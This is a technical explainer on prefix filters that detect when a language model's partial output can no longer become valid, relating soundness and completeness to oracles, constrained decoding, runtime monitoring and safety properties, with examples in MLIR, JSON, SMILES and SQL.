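# Sound and complete prefix filters: recognising unfinished output that can no longer become valid

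## Language models, validity checks and unfinished output

A prefix filter is a program that reads a language model's output while the model is still writing, and rejects it once it contains a mistake that no continuation can repair. A simple case comes from MLIR, a text format in which compilers hold programs on their way to machine code. Its `torch` dialect contains the operators of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. A line beginning `%5 = torch.aten.relu %4` applies the operator `torch.aten.relu` to the value `%4` and names the result `%5`. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni found in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, often writes `torch.aten.softmax` where the operator should go. The dialect has no operator of that name, so the program will not compile however it ends, and anything the model writes after the bad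 operator is wasted.

Later code in the program cannot supply the missing operator. *Torch-MLIR*, a talk by Silva and Elangovan (2021) on the project behind the dialect, explains that a script generates the operators from PyTorch's registry, so the list is fixed before the model starts writing. MLIR's tools report an unknown name with an error of the form "custom op 'mytoy.constant' is unknown", which a user quoted in the forum thread *Error : custom op is unknown*.

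Some valid operator names continue after a dot, as `torch.aten.add.Tensor` does, and PyTorch registers softmax under the longer name `softmax.int`. A model that has written `torch.aten.softmax` can therefore still add `.int` and be right. Once it writes a space after the name, the program can no longer become valid. Kim and colleagues obtained a filter for this name and two related ones, and its pattern matches only once a whitespace character appears. The filter stopped 130 attempts while Qwen2.5-7B was producing a set of 200 programs.

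A prefix filter checks the beginning of an output to determine whether the finished output can still be valid. It can err by stopping a program that would have compiled or by letting one continue that no longer can. Soundness and completeness, defined in the next section, mean that the filter avoids these two errors. Kim and colleagues introduced the term "prefix filter" in May 2026, but the idea is older. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) describes a parser that keeps a growing set of "rejected prefixes", short byte sequences after which no valid reading of the input remains. If `aaac` is such a sequence, the parser can discard the input `aaacdefrf` after four characters.

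### How a language model writes

A language model writes in tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. Modern vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2027, *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*). A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a few punctuation marks, and its boundaries need not match the units of the language the model is writing in. The keyword `true` may be one token, or the model may write `tru` as one token and the `e` in the next. A single token may also hold two closing brackets that belong to different structures. Different token sequences can spell the same text. For example, a model can write 12 as one token or as a 1 followed by a 2.

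Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary and for a special end marker. This is the next-token distribution. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities and appending it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the process repeats until the draw produces the end marker. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product with one factor for each token:

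P(a₁a₂…aₙ) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × … × P(aₙ | a₁…aₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given everything before it. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model meant to write sums such as `1+0+1`. The model assigns each character of `0++` a probability of 0.45 given the characters before it, so about 9% of its outputs begin with `0++` (0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.09), although no sum begins that way.

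Ordinary sampling only appends, so a wrong token stays in the text, and the model conditions every later token on it. Each token also takes a full pass through the network, so a 500-token text that can no longer become valid takes as many passes as a valid one of the same length. Parys and colleagues therefore measure the computation a method uses in passes per valid output.

The text written so far is a prefix of the model's final output. A prefix may already be a valid output, such as `1+0`, or it may be invalid but still have a valid continuation, such as `1+`.

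### Oracles

A separate test determines whether a finished output is valid. Kim and colleagues call this test an oracle and define it as a function that takes a string and returns true or false. An oracle is usually an ordinary piece of software, and "valid" means only that the oracle returns true for the string.

A compiler is the most familiar example. For MLIR, Kim and colleagues used a tool named `torch-mlir-opt`, which either compiles the program or returns an error message. For TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types, they used the language's own compiler. A program that compiles may still do the wrong thing. The TypeScript tasks asked for functions that solve particular problems, but the oracle checked only that they compiled.

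A JSON parser is a simpler oracle. JSON is a notation for exchanging data between programs, and the official standard, Bray's *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (2017), describes it as a small set of formatting rules. Bhat and colleagues give the example of a model that has to return a city, a number of days and a temperature unit, and writes `{city:"Paris", days:3, unit:C,}`. The content is right, but JSON requires quotation marks around `city`, so no continuation can make the output valid once the model has written the second character. A parser that follows TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, a specification from the committee responsible for JavaScript, should not accept such a text. The specification also lets parsers add their own restrictions, so one conforming parser may reject a text that another accepts, and the validity of JSON output should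 be judged relative to a particular parser.

In chemistry, the oracle can be RDKit, an open-source toolkit that reads molecules in the SMILES notation. SMILES represents a molecule as a line of characters, with letters for atoms, parentheses for branches and matching digits where a ring closes. RDKit returns a molecule object if the string makes chemical sense and `None` if it does not. For example, it returns `None` for `CO(C)C` because the string attaches three carbon atoms to an oxygen atom, which is more than oxygen's valence permits.

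The fourth oracle works on ordinary prose. Kim and colleagues had models summarise conversations between employees and a personnel department without revealing private information. Their dataset lists the private details in each conversation, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. The oracle returns false if any of these details appears in the summary, so a summary that identifies someone by description alone would pass.

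These programs check finished strings, and their results can mislead when the string is unfinished. RDKit rejects the SMILES string `c1ccccc` because its ring is still open, but adding `1` gives benzene, `c1ccccc1`. The unfinished string is therefore a live prefix, meaning that some continuation is valid. RDKit also rejects `CO(C)C`, which is a dead prefix, meaning that no continuation is valid, because the oxygen has too many bonds and no further character can remove one. The oracle returns the same answer for both strings. Telling them apart requires knowledge of what may still follow, which the oracle does not provide.

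### Grammars

A grammar is a finite set of rules that generates every string of a language and no others. Parys and colleagues use a very small one for sums of the digits 0 and 1. Leaving out the end marker, it reads:

E ::= d | d + E, where d is 0 or 1

In words, a sum is either a single digit, or a digit followed by a plus sign and another sum. Because the second option contains a sum, the two options cover infinitely many strings. Applying the second option twice and then the first produces `1+0+1`. No sequence of choices produces `0++` or any longer string that begins with it, because a digit has to follow each plus sign. Grammars for real programming languages work the same way but have many more rules. Software usually applies them in two stages. A lexer groups characters into units such as numbers and names, and then a parser checks the order of those units.

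A grammar can replace the oracle only where validity depends on syntax alone, as it nearly does in JSON. In TypeScript, a grammar can require that an assignment consist of a name, an equals sign and an expression, but whether the value has the right type for the variable depends on a declaration that may be many lines earlier. Kim and colleagues point out that grammars alone cannot capture such properties, so a string may satisfy the grammar and still fail to compile.

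### Rejection sampling

The simplest way to get valid output from an unreliable model is rejection sampling, which draws whole outputs one at a time and discards each one the oracle rejects, until one passes. It requires no grammar and no knowledge of why outputs fail.

Rejection sampling also preserves the relative probabilities that the model gives to valid outputs. If the model writes one valid program twice as often as another, rejection sampling returns it twice as often too. It returns a valid output w with probability P(w)/V, where P(w) is the probability that the model gives to w and V is the total probability that it gives to all valid outputs. Parys and colleagues take this distribution as the target for any exact method. It matters most to people who want many varied samples, such as those who test a database engine with machine-written inputs.

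Each valid output takes 1/V draws on average. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B, a larger relative of the model in the opening example, wrote MLIR functions that compiled 27.5 per cent of the time, which means an average of between three and four draws for each success. Parys and colleagues report that in many structured domains fewer than one draw in a hundred passes. The oracle may also be unavailable. The leak detector relies on a list of private details that comes with the dataset, and a new conversation would presumably not have one.

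Plain rejection sampling also finishes every draw before testing it. Suppose one draw in four is valid, every draw runs to 300 tokens, and each bad draw can no longer become valid after token 60. Getting one valid draw then takes 1,200 tokens on average. Early rejection uses a filter to stop each bad draw at token 60, which reduces the average to three failures of 60 tokens and one success of 300, or 480 tokens in all. It saves less when mistakes come late, and Kim and colleagues found that Llama3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, often spoils a TypeScript answer at the very end by adding an explanation after the code.

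Early rejection leaves the distribution P(w)/V unchanged as long as the filter stops only draws that can no longer become valid and the oracle still tests every completed draw. If the filter also stops some draws that would have become valid, those outputs can never appear in the results, however many times one samples.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding intervenes before each token instead of discarding a text afterwards. A program, usually built from a grammar, examines the prefix and works out which next tokens could still lead to a valid output. The sampler sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest to add up to one. Bhat and colleagues illustrate this with sums that may contain parentheses. After `1`, the mask allows a plus sign but not a closing parenthesis, because there is nothing to close. After `(1`, it allows the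 closing parenthesis. A later section explains how a program can do this quickly for a whole vocabulary.

Constrained decoding spares the model from starting again after each mistake, but its outputs follow a different distribution from those of rejection sampling. Imagine a model that begins its output with A nine times in ten and with B otherwise. Only one in a hundred of its continuations after A is valid, while all those after B are. With rejection sampling, only about 8 per cent of the outputs returned begin with A (0.009 out of 0.109). Constrained decoding allows A because it has some valid continuation, so the model still picks A 90 per cent of the time, and the mask then forces it into continuations that it would rarely have chosen. Parys and colleagues describe this distortion as a general property of masking one token at a time. They add that the procedure sometimes fails to finish,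 for instance when a model keeps opening brackets. The mask allows each new bracket because a valid ending still exists, but it does not make the model write that ending.

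## What soundness and completeness mean for a prefix filter

A sound filter never rejects a live prefix (a wrong rejection), and a complete filter never lets a dead prefix pass (a miss). Kim and colleagues define both properties relative to an oracle, so the same filter may be sound for one compiler and unsound for another.

Their definition treats a filter as a function that takes a text and returns true or false. The filter triggers on a text when it returns false. Write O for the oracle, s for a prefix, and st for the text that results from adding the suffix t to s. Let D be the set of dead prefixes and F the set of prefixes on which the filter triggers:

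D = {s : O(st) = false for every suffix t}

F = {s : the filter triggers on s}

| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | F ⊆ D | If the filter triggers on a prefix, no suffix can make that prefix valid. |
| Complete | D ⊆ F | If no suffix can make a prefix valid, the filter triggers on it. |
| Exact | F = D | The filter triggers on a prefix if and only if no suffix can make it valid. |

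A wrong rejection is a prefix that the filter rejects (in F) but that could still become valid (outside D). A miss is a prefix that can no longer become valid (in D) but that the filter doesn't reject (outside F). A sound filter has no wrong rejections, and a complete filter has no misses.

The suffix t may be empty, so every valid output is a live prefix, and no dead prefix is valid as it stands. A sound filter therefore never triggers on a valid output or any prefix of one.

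The code in Kim and colleagues' paper uses the opposite return values from their definition. Their Python filter for `torch.aten.softmax` returns `True` when it finds the bad operator, whereas the formal filter returns false. "Trigger" means rejection under both conventions.

### A small oracle: sums of odd integers

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces its system for constrained decoding with a toy task: "Generate a sum of odd integers whose total is even." A sum is written here as whole numbers joined by plus signs, without spaces. The oracle accepts `5+7`. It rejects `2+2` because the numbers are even, `1+1+1` because the total is odd, and `banana` because it is not a sum.

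Suppose the model has written `1+2`. The oracle would reject this text, since 2 is even and the total is 3. But the 2 may be the first digit of a longer number, and Nagy and colleagues point out that the model can still reach `1+221`, which is valid. The prefix `1+2` is therefore live. If the model writes a plus sign next, the number 2 is finished and stays in the sum, so `1+2+` is dead.

For this oracle, a prefix is dead exactly when it contains a character that is neither a digit nor a plus sign, or a plus sign that does not come directly after an odd digit. The second condition covers a plus sign at the start, two plus signs in a row, and a plus sign right after an even number.

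The rule has to hold in both directions. If a prefix breaks it, later text cannot remove the stray character or change the number before the plus sign, so the prefix is dead. If a prefix follows it, some continuation always makes the text valid. Appending the digit 1 makes the last number odd or starts a new odd number, so every number in the sum is then odd. If the count of numbers is even, the total is even and the text is valid. If the count is odd, appending `+1` makes it even. The even-total requirement therefore never makes a prefix dead by itself. For example, `1+1+1` is invalid but live.

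The table gives four filters for this oracle and shows what each does with three prefixes.

| The filter rejects any prefix that contains | `1+2` (live) | `1+2+` (dead) | `1++` (dead) | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a character other than a digit or plus sign, or a plus sign not directly after an odd digit | passes | rejects | rejects | exact |
| an even digit directly followed by a plus sign | passes | rejects | passes | sound only |
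| a character other than an odd digit or plus sign, or a plus sign not directly after an odd digit | rejects | rejects | rejects | complete only |
| an even digit | rejects | rejects | passes | neither |

The filter that is complete but not sound requires every digit to be odd, an easy mistake to make when the task only requires every number to be odd. It rejects every dead prefix, but it also blocks valid sums such as `1+221`. The filter that looks for any even digit makes the same mistake and also fails to reject `1++`.

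A filter is unsound if it rejects even one live prefix, and incomplete if it passes even one dead prefix. The three columns of examples cannot prove the positive entries in the table, which depend on the argument about all prefixes.

Even the exact filter does not replace the oracle, because it checks only whether a text could be completed into a valid output. It correctly passes `1+2`, but if the model then draws the end marker, the finished output is invalid. Bhat and colleagues have a separate rule for this case in their checker for constrained decoding, which allows the end marker only if the text is already valid. With early rejection, the oracle catches these invalid outputs by testing each completed draw.

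### What follows from the definitions

A filter that never triggers is sound for every oracle, because F is then empty, and one that always triggers is complete for every oracle, so neither property alone makes a filter useful. The same problem occurs in runtime monitoring, in which one program watches another program's events and reports violations of a specification. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) note that a monitor with no guarantee beyond soundness may never reach a verdict, and suggest that it should flag at least one run to be of any use.

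Another complete filter, which needs no design work, runs the oracle on the unfinished text and rejects whatever the oracle rejects. Every dead prefix is invalid, so this filter misses none. But it is nearly useless, because it also rejects prefixes that could still become valid. For the odd sums, it rejects the empty text, before the model has written anything. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, warn against using ordinary parsers and type checkers during generation for this reason.

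Every extension of a dead prefix is dead. If s is dead, any continuation of a longer text st is also a continuation of s, so it is invalid. An output that can no longer become valid therefore has a first dead prefix, with only live prefixes before it and only dead ones after it. In `1+2+3` the prefixes `1`, `1+` and `1+2` are live, and `1+2+` is the first dead one. A sound filter never triggers before the first dead prefix, and a complete filter that runs on every prefix triggers there at the latest.

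The set F need not have the same regularity, because a filter can trigger on a string but not on a longer string that begins with it. Suppose a filter triggers when the last two characters are an even digit and a plus sign. It is sound, and it triggers on `1+2+` but not on `1+2+3`. This matters because models write in tokens, which can be several characters long. If the model has written `1+2` and its next token is `+3`, a filter applied after each token is never applied to `1+2+`, so it misses the bad sum.

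The remedy is to reject a text if the rule triggers on any prefix of it. A sound filter stays sound after this change, because every continuation of a dead prefix is also dead. Aceto and colleagues define a monitor so that once it rejects a sequence of events, it must reject every continuation. Kim and colleagues do not require this of a filter, but their softmax filter does it anyway, because it searches the whole text and nothing the model appends can undo a match.

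Completeness also requires a filter to reject a dead prefix as soon as it appears. A filter that rejects a misplaced plus sign only once another character follows it is incomplete, because it passes the dead prefix `1+2+`. Yet it catches every draw that continues after the mistake, one character late. Research on runtime monitoring has separate terms for immediate and late detection. It calls a dead prefix a "bad prefix", a term that *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) traces to Kupferman and Vardi. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (2020) calls an automaton "tight" if it accepts exactly the bad prefixes, and "fine" if it accepts only bad prefixes, including at least one from every violating sequence. These definitions concern infinite sequences of events, but the distinction also applies to prefix filters. An exact filter is tight, and the filter that reacts one character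 late is fine but not tight. In practice the delay may matter very little, but calling a filter incomplete does not specify whether it reacts late or not at all.

### Combining filters

Kim and colleagues learn many small filters, for example 132 for TypeScript written by Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model they tested. They run every filter on the current prefix and reject the prefix if any filter triggers. The combined filter therefore triggers on the union of the individual sets, F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ. If each of these sets lies inside D, their union does too, so combining sound filters gives a sound filter, and nobody has to check how they interact.

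Adding a filter never increases the number of misses, but it never removes a wrong rejection either, so the combination of all 132 filters is sound only if every one of them is strictly sound. In practice, Kim and colleagues settle for distributional soundness, which limits how often a filter rejects valid outputs that the model actually writes. The small error rates of many such filters can add up.

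Filters can be complete in combination even if none of them is complete alone. For example, the exact filter for odd sums can be split into three sound filters. The first rejects any character that is neither a digit nor a plus sign, the second rejects a plus sign that does not follow a digit, and the third rejects an even digit directly followed by a plus sign. Together they reject every dead prefix, although each one misses some.

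One can also combine filters more cautiously, by rejecting a prefix only if all of them reject it. The set of rejected prefixes is then the intersection of the individual sets. If at least one filter is sound, this intersection lies inside D, so no live prefix is rejected even if the other filters make mistakes. However, the combination is complete only if every filter in it is complete.

Running exact filters for separate requirements together gives a filter that is still sound but can miss dead prefixes. Suppose one requirement is that the output contain exactly three odd integers, and another is that its total be even. After `1`, the model can go on to write `1+1+1`, which meets the first requirement, or `1+1`, which meets the second, so both filters pass `1`. But three odd integers always have an odd total, so no output meets both requirements and every prefix is dead, including the empty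 one. Nagy and colleagues can detect such conflicts because their system applies all the requirements to one set of possible programs before it checks whether any program is left.

### Changing the oracle

If an oracle is replaced with a stricter one, the set of valid outputs shrinks and the set of dead prefixes grows or stays the same. Sound filters therefore stay sound, but a complete filter may fail to reject some of the newly dead prefixes. If the new oracle is more lenient, complete filters stay complete, but sound ones may reject prefixes that are now live.

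Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, give an example from two versions of Java. Java 25 accepts every Java 8 program and has features that Java 8 lacks. If somebody needs Java 8 programs, an exact filter for Java 25 is sound but lets the newer features through. An exact filter for Java 8 is complete for Java 25 but wrongly rejects every program that uses a new feature.

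A grammar and a compiler are related as in the first of these cases. Any program that compiles also satisfies the grammar of its language, so a prefix with no grammatical continuation has no continuation that compiles. A filter that is exact for the grammar is therefore sound for the compiler, but it is not complete, because it passes type errors. Like the Java 8 filter, a checker that supports only part of a language may be exact for that part and still reject good programs in the full language.

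### False positives and false negatives

The natural "positive" result for a filter is a trigger, so a wrong rejection is a false positive and a miss is a false negative. A sound filter has no false positives, so if it triggers at all, it has perfect precision, meaning that all its triggers are correct. A complete filter has no false negatives, so it has perfect recall, meaning that it catches every dead prefix.

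Other authors count acceptance as the positive result. Biagiola and colleagues use "false positives" for invalid programs that a checker accepts and "false negatives" for valid ones that it rejects. A paper on filters would swap these two labels.

The meaning of "sound" shifts in the same way. In a set of lecture slides, Yannis Smaragdakis of the University of Athens defines an analysis as sound if its claims are true, which covers all the uses. Soundness therefore rules out opposite mistakes when the claims are opposite. If the claim is that a program contains a race, a bug in which the result depends on the timing of parallel steps, then every race a sound analysis reports is real. A type checker's claim is that a program is free of type errors, so a sound type checker never accepts a program that has one, though it may reject harmless programs.

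In a prefix filter, rejection is the claim that the text can no longer become valid. Most papers on constrained decoding instead describe a prefix checker, in which acceptance is the claim that the text can still become valid.

### Why a sound filter is a complete checker

Any filter becomes a checker if one reads "does not trigger" as "accepts". Nagy and colleagues define a complete checker as one that accepts every prefix with a valid continuation. The step from there to a sound filter is a contraposition, the rule that "if A then B" means the same as "if not B then not A":

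1. If s is live, the checker accepts s. (The checker is complete.)
2. If the checker does not accept s, then s is not live. (Contraposition of line 1.)
3. If the filter triggers on s, then s is dead. (Line 2 in filter terms, so the filter is sound.)

A sound checker accepts only live prefixes, so when used as a filter it is complete, meaning that it triggers on every dead prefix. This change of terms causes no confusion when a checker is both sound and complete, but it causes the most when only one property holds. Mündler and colleagues describe the search at the centre of their type checker as sound but incomplete, because it may fail to find a valid continuation that exists. Used as a filter, such a checker is complete but not sound, because it rejects every dead prefix and some live ones.

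### How other papers use the two words

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives compiler feedback on unfinished code to a model, and uses both words as Nagy and colleagues do. Bhat and colleagues apply them to single tokens. Their checker is complete if it allows every token that leaves a valid continuation possible, and sound if every token it allows after a live prefix leads to another live prefix. They need no rule for dead prefixes, because generation under a sound checker starts from a live prefix and never reaches a dead one. A prefix filter must handle dead prefixes, because with early rejection the model writes freely and can reach them.

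Biagiola and colleagues define soundness and completeness in terms of finished programs. A checker is sound if every program it permits is valid, and complete if it permits every valid program. This definition usually agrees with the one based on prefixes, but the odd sums are an exception. A checker that permits any sum of odd integers, whatever the total, accepts `1+1+1` as a finished output, so it is unsound by the first definition. But every prefix it accepts has a valid continuation, so it is sound by the definition of Nagy and colleagues. The results differ because only the definition based on finished programs takes into account where the model may stop.

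Nagy and colleagues also apply the terms "sound" and "complete" to the whole generation procedure. The procedure is sound if everything it returns is valid. This can hold even with an unsound checker, because their algorithm tests each finished output before returning it. If the filter misses a prefix that can no longer become valid, the procedure wastes computation but still returns only valid output.

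The corresponding notion of completeness compares constrained generation with ordinary generation. Nagy and colleagues prove that if the checker is complete, constrained generation can return every valid output that ordinary generation can, with at least as high a probability. The proof covers two common sampling methods, which draw each token either from the k most probable tokens or from the smallest group whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. It does not extend to deterministic beam search, which keeps a few promising texts and drops the rest. When a dead prefix is discarded, beam search may use its place to explore another text and so end with a different answer.

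*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) calls a decoding method "minimally invasive" if it can still generate every valid output that the unconstrained model can generate for the same prompt. A sound filter ensures this, since it never rejects the beginning of a valid output. Decoding with an unsound filter can also be minimally invasive, if the only live prefixes the filter rejects are ones the model would never write.

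In runtime monitoring, a sound monitor rejects only what violates the specification, so "sound" has the same sense as in Kim and colleagues, at least for rejections. Nagy and colleagues call their prefix checker a monitor but use "sound" for the opposite property, which makes the phrase "sound monitor" ambiguous. The monitoring term "violation-complete" can also mislead. Aceto and colleagues apply it to a monitor that rejects every violating sequence, including one that has only stopped too early. For the odd sums, such a monitor would have to reject `1+2`. Since its verdicts are final, it would also have to reject `1+221`, which is valid. No monitor can therefore be both sound and violation-complete for this oracle, although an exact filter exists.

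In runtime enforcement, the monitor can also change or block what the program it watches does. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) gives the most widely used definition, which requires soundness and transparency. Soundness means that all output behaviour obeys the specification. Transparency means that if a run already obeys the specification, the monitor outputs an equivalent run. Transparency is the counterpart of a filter's soundness. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) shows why enforcement needs transparency, using a monitor that blocks the first input of a well-behaved system, leaving it stuck forever. The enforcement is still sound because nothing forbidden happens. A prefix filter that always triggers has the same effect on a language model.

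The table lists the terms by the two guarantees that they express.

| Work | What it describes | Rejects no live prefix | Passes no dead prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | prefix filter | sound | complete |
| Nagy and colleagues | monitor (a prefix checker) | complete | sound |
| Mündler and colleagues | type-aware prefix checker | complete | sound |
| Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues | generative compiler | complete | sound |
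| Bhat and colleagues | checker for next tokens | complete | sound |
| Biagiola and colleagues | constrainer | complete | sound, judged by finished programs |
| *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* | decoding method | minimally invasive, a weaker condition | no special term |
| Aceto and colleagues | runtime monitor | sound | violation-complete, a stronger condition |
| *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* | enforcing monitor | transparent | sound, judged by what comes out |

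## When a prefix can no longer become valid, and whether that is decidable

Some mistakes are final as soon as the model makes them, while others can be repaired until much later in the text, depending on whether the oracle forbids certain content or requires it. Most real oracles do both.

### Forbidden and required content

The leak detector that Kim and colleagues used for personnel summaries rejects a summary only if it contains one of the private values listed for the conversation. Further text cannot remove a listed value, so a prefix that contains one is dead. A prefix that contains none already passes the oracle, so it is live. Running the oracle on unfinished text therefore gives an exact filter for leaks, although it is nearly useless for the odd sums.

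Suppose an oracle accepts a summary only if it contains the words "time off". The model can always add them later, so no prefix is dead. The only sound filter for this oracle is therefore the one that never triggers, and it is also complete.

A requirement creates dead prefixes if it concerns a part of the text that can end before the whole text does. For example, a TypeScript function that declares `number` as its return type cannot have an empty body. While the body is open, the model can still write a `return` statement. If the model closes an empty body, the prefix is dead from the closing brace onwards. Kim and colleagues list a missing return value among the most common errors in their TypeScript experiments.

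### Brackets, later definitions and longer names

Every opening bracket must be closed later, and a closing bracket may not appear when none is open. If the oracle checks only that brackets of a single kind balance, a counter can recognise the dead prefixes. It goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket, and the prefix is dead once the count falls below zero. So `(()` is live and `())` is dead. With several kinds of bracket, counting each kind separately is not enough. The prefix `([)` is dead because the square bracket has to close first, although no count has fallen below zero. The program must remember the order of the open brackets. The checker that Bhat and colleagues built does this with a stack, a list in which the program adds and removes entries only at one end.

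Many programming languages let a program use a name before defining it, so an undefined name is not necessarily a mistake. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues give an example in Rust, which restricts when a program may change data that a variable still refers to. Their code makes `tag` refer to the start of a message, deletes that part of the message, and then continues with `let prio = tag`. Using the variable `tag` after the deletion is an error, but the prefix is still live because `tag` may be the beginning of another name, such as that of a function the model defines later. If the model writes a dot next, the name can only refer to the existing variable, and the prefix is dead. A filter that rejected the earlier prefix would be unsound, even though hardly any programmer would choose the continuation that keeps it live.

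The order of clauses in SQL causes the same difficulty. A query lists its columns after `SELECT` before it names its tables after `FROM`, where it can also give a table a temporary name. The prefix `SELECT results.status` therefore doesn't determine which table `results` will stand for. *GRID* (2026), which describes a system for constraining SQL output, concludes that no left-to-right grammar mask can enforce rules about the columns of particular tables. It leaves those rules to a check on the completed statement.

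Even when the table is known, a column name that does not exist may be the start of one that does. Kim and colleagues had models query a database with 13 tables and 94 columns, using PostgreSQL as the oracle. Llama3.1-8B often wrote `results.status`, a column that does not exist. GPT-5.4-mini, the larger model that generated the candidate filters, produced one that rejects this name. But the table has a column called `results.statusId`, so a query that has reached `results.status` may be partway through a valid name. The prefix is therefore live, and the filter is unsound. A validation step discarded this filter and others like it, and the remaining filters caught fewer than one in ten of Llama3.1-8B's invalid queries.

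The fault is easy to overlook in the filter's code. In the simplified version that Kim and colleagues print, the pattern requires a word boundary after `status`, so it does not match a finished query that contains `results.statusId`. But the end of the text also counts as a word boundary, so the pattern matches when the unfinished query ends in `results.status`, and early rejection would stop the query there. Testing the filter only on finished queries would not reveal this.

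Kim and colleagues treat such errors as ones that prefix filters cannot soundly capture. That is true while the output ends at the name, but a filter can wait for the next character. Once the query has fixed the table, `results.status` followed by a space can no longer become `results.statusId`, so the prefix can no longer become valid. Their own filter for `torch.aten.softmax` waits for whitespace in this way. The leak detector would also have to wait if it matched names as whole words, because a summary that ends in "Ann" may continue as "Annual".

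*GRID* also reports the opposite mistake, in which a checker accepted a dead prefix. The system compared each unfinished column name with a list of the database's names and used a separate pattern to restrict the characters in a name. One database in Spider, a public collection for testing SQL generation, has a column called `Official_ratings_(millions)`, but the pattern did not allow parentheses. Every beginning of this name matched the list, but the pattern blocked every token that could complete it. Within 100 generations, the model reached a point where the mask allowed no token.

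### Safety properties and bad prefixes

Computer scientists drew the distinction between forbidding and requiring long before language models existed, in the study of programs that run in parallel. In this theory an execution is an infinite sequence of states, and a property is a set of executions. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, call a property P a safety property if every violation contains an irremediable "bad thing" at an identifiable point. Write σ for an execution and σᵢ for its first i states. P is a safety property if the following holds for every σ:

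if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

Mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must never be in a critical section of their code at the same time, is an example of a safety property. If the rule is broken, nothing later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, such as a program finishing. No finite beginning of an execution rules this out. Alpern and Schneider call a beginning "live" if some continuation satisfies the property, and "live prefix" has the same meaning here.

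A beginning that is not live is a bad prefix. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) illustrates this with a language that contains only two infinite words, all zeros and all ones. Every other infinite word contains `01` or `10`, and a prefix that contains either cannot be continued into a word in the language. Every word outside the language therefore has a bad prefix, which makes the language a safety property.

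Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The same split works for finite outputs. The odd sums with an even total are the texts that meet both of these conditions:

- The text contains only digits and plus signs, and every plus sign comes directly after an odd digit.
- The text ends in an odd digit and contains an odd number of plus signs.

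The exact filter for this oracle checks the first condition. Any text can be extended to meet the second, for instance by adding `1` or `+1`, so a sound filter can enforce only the first. The oracle has to check the second when the model stops.

With finite outputs, a text can also be invalid merely because it stops too early. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) distinguishes four verdicts on a sequence of events that may or may not continue. They apply directly to text:

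| Verdict | Meaning for a prefix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| temporarily satisfied | valid now, but some continuation is invalid | `1+1` in the odd sums |
| permanently satisfied | valid now and with every continuation | a summary with the required words "time off" |
| temporarily violated | invalid now, but live | `1+2` in the odd sums |
| permanently violated | dead | `1+2+` in the odd sums |

Once a verdict is permanent, the monitor can stop watching. A filter could likewise switch itself off after permanent satisfaction.

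*Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) points out that a safety property over finite sequences is never temporarily violated. By definition, every violating sequence has a bad prefix, and every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so no extension of the violating sequence can be valid. An oracle for finite outputs therefore expresses a safety property exactly when every prefix of a valid output is also valid. The leak detector meets this condition. JSON does not, since `{` begins a valid object but is not valid JSON on its own, and MLIR programs and SMILES strings also fail it. The oracles for these three formats have both dead prefixes and invalid prefixes that are still live, and a filter has to tell them apart.

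Kupferman and Vardi also worked out how large an automaton must be to recognise every bad prefix. They used formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences such as "p always holds". A tight automaton, which accepts all the bad prefixes, can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A fine automaton, which may react late, is much smaller for the formulas that people naturally write, and they judge that it brings almost all the practical benefit.

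One of the paper's examples suggests why detecting a violation immediately could take more computation than detecting it late. The formula requires that at every step either p holds or, at the next step, q both holds and fails. The second alternative is contradictory, so no continuation can satisfy the formula once p fails. To report this immediately, a monitor has to detect the contradiction, which can take a lot of computation in a longer formula. A monitor that waits one step can check q, find that it has not both held and failed, and report the violation then. Similarly, a prefix filter may have to reason about every possible continuation to detect a violation immediately, but it only has to read what the model has written to detect one late.

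### Regular and context-free languages

A question is decidable if some program answers it correctly for every input and always finishes. An exact filter can exist only if it is decidable whether a prefix is dead.

Whether a prefix can still become valid is decidable, and checking takes little computation, if the valid outputs form a regular language, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise them. Such an automaton has a fixed number of states, changes state as it reads each character, and accepts the text if it ends in an accepting state. A prefix is dead exactly when the automaton, after reading it, is in a state from which no accepting state is reachable. A program can find these dead states in advance by searching backwards from the accepting states, so the filter only has to look up the current state.

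A five-state automaton can recognise the odd sums. Four of the states record whether the number of plus signs so far is even or odd, and whether the text ends in an odd digit. The fifth is a trap, which the automaton enters at a stray character or a misplaced plus sign and never leaves. The automaton accepts only in the state for an odd number of plus signs and an odd last digit. It can reach that state from any of the first four, so a prefix is dead exactly when the automaton is in the trap.

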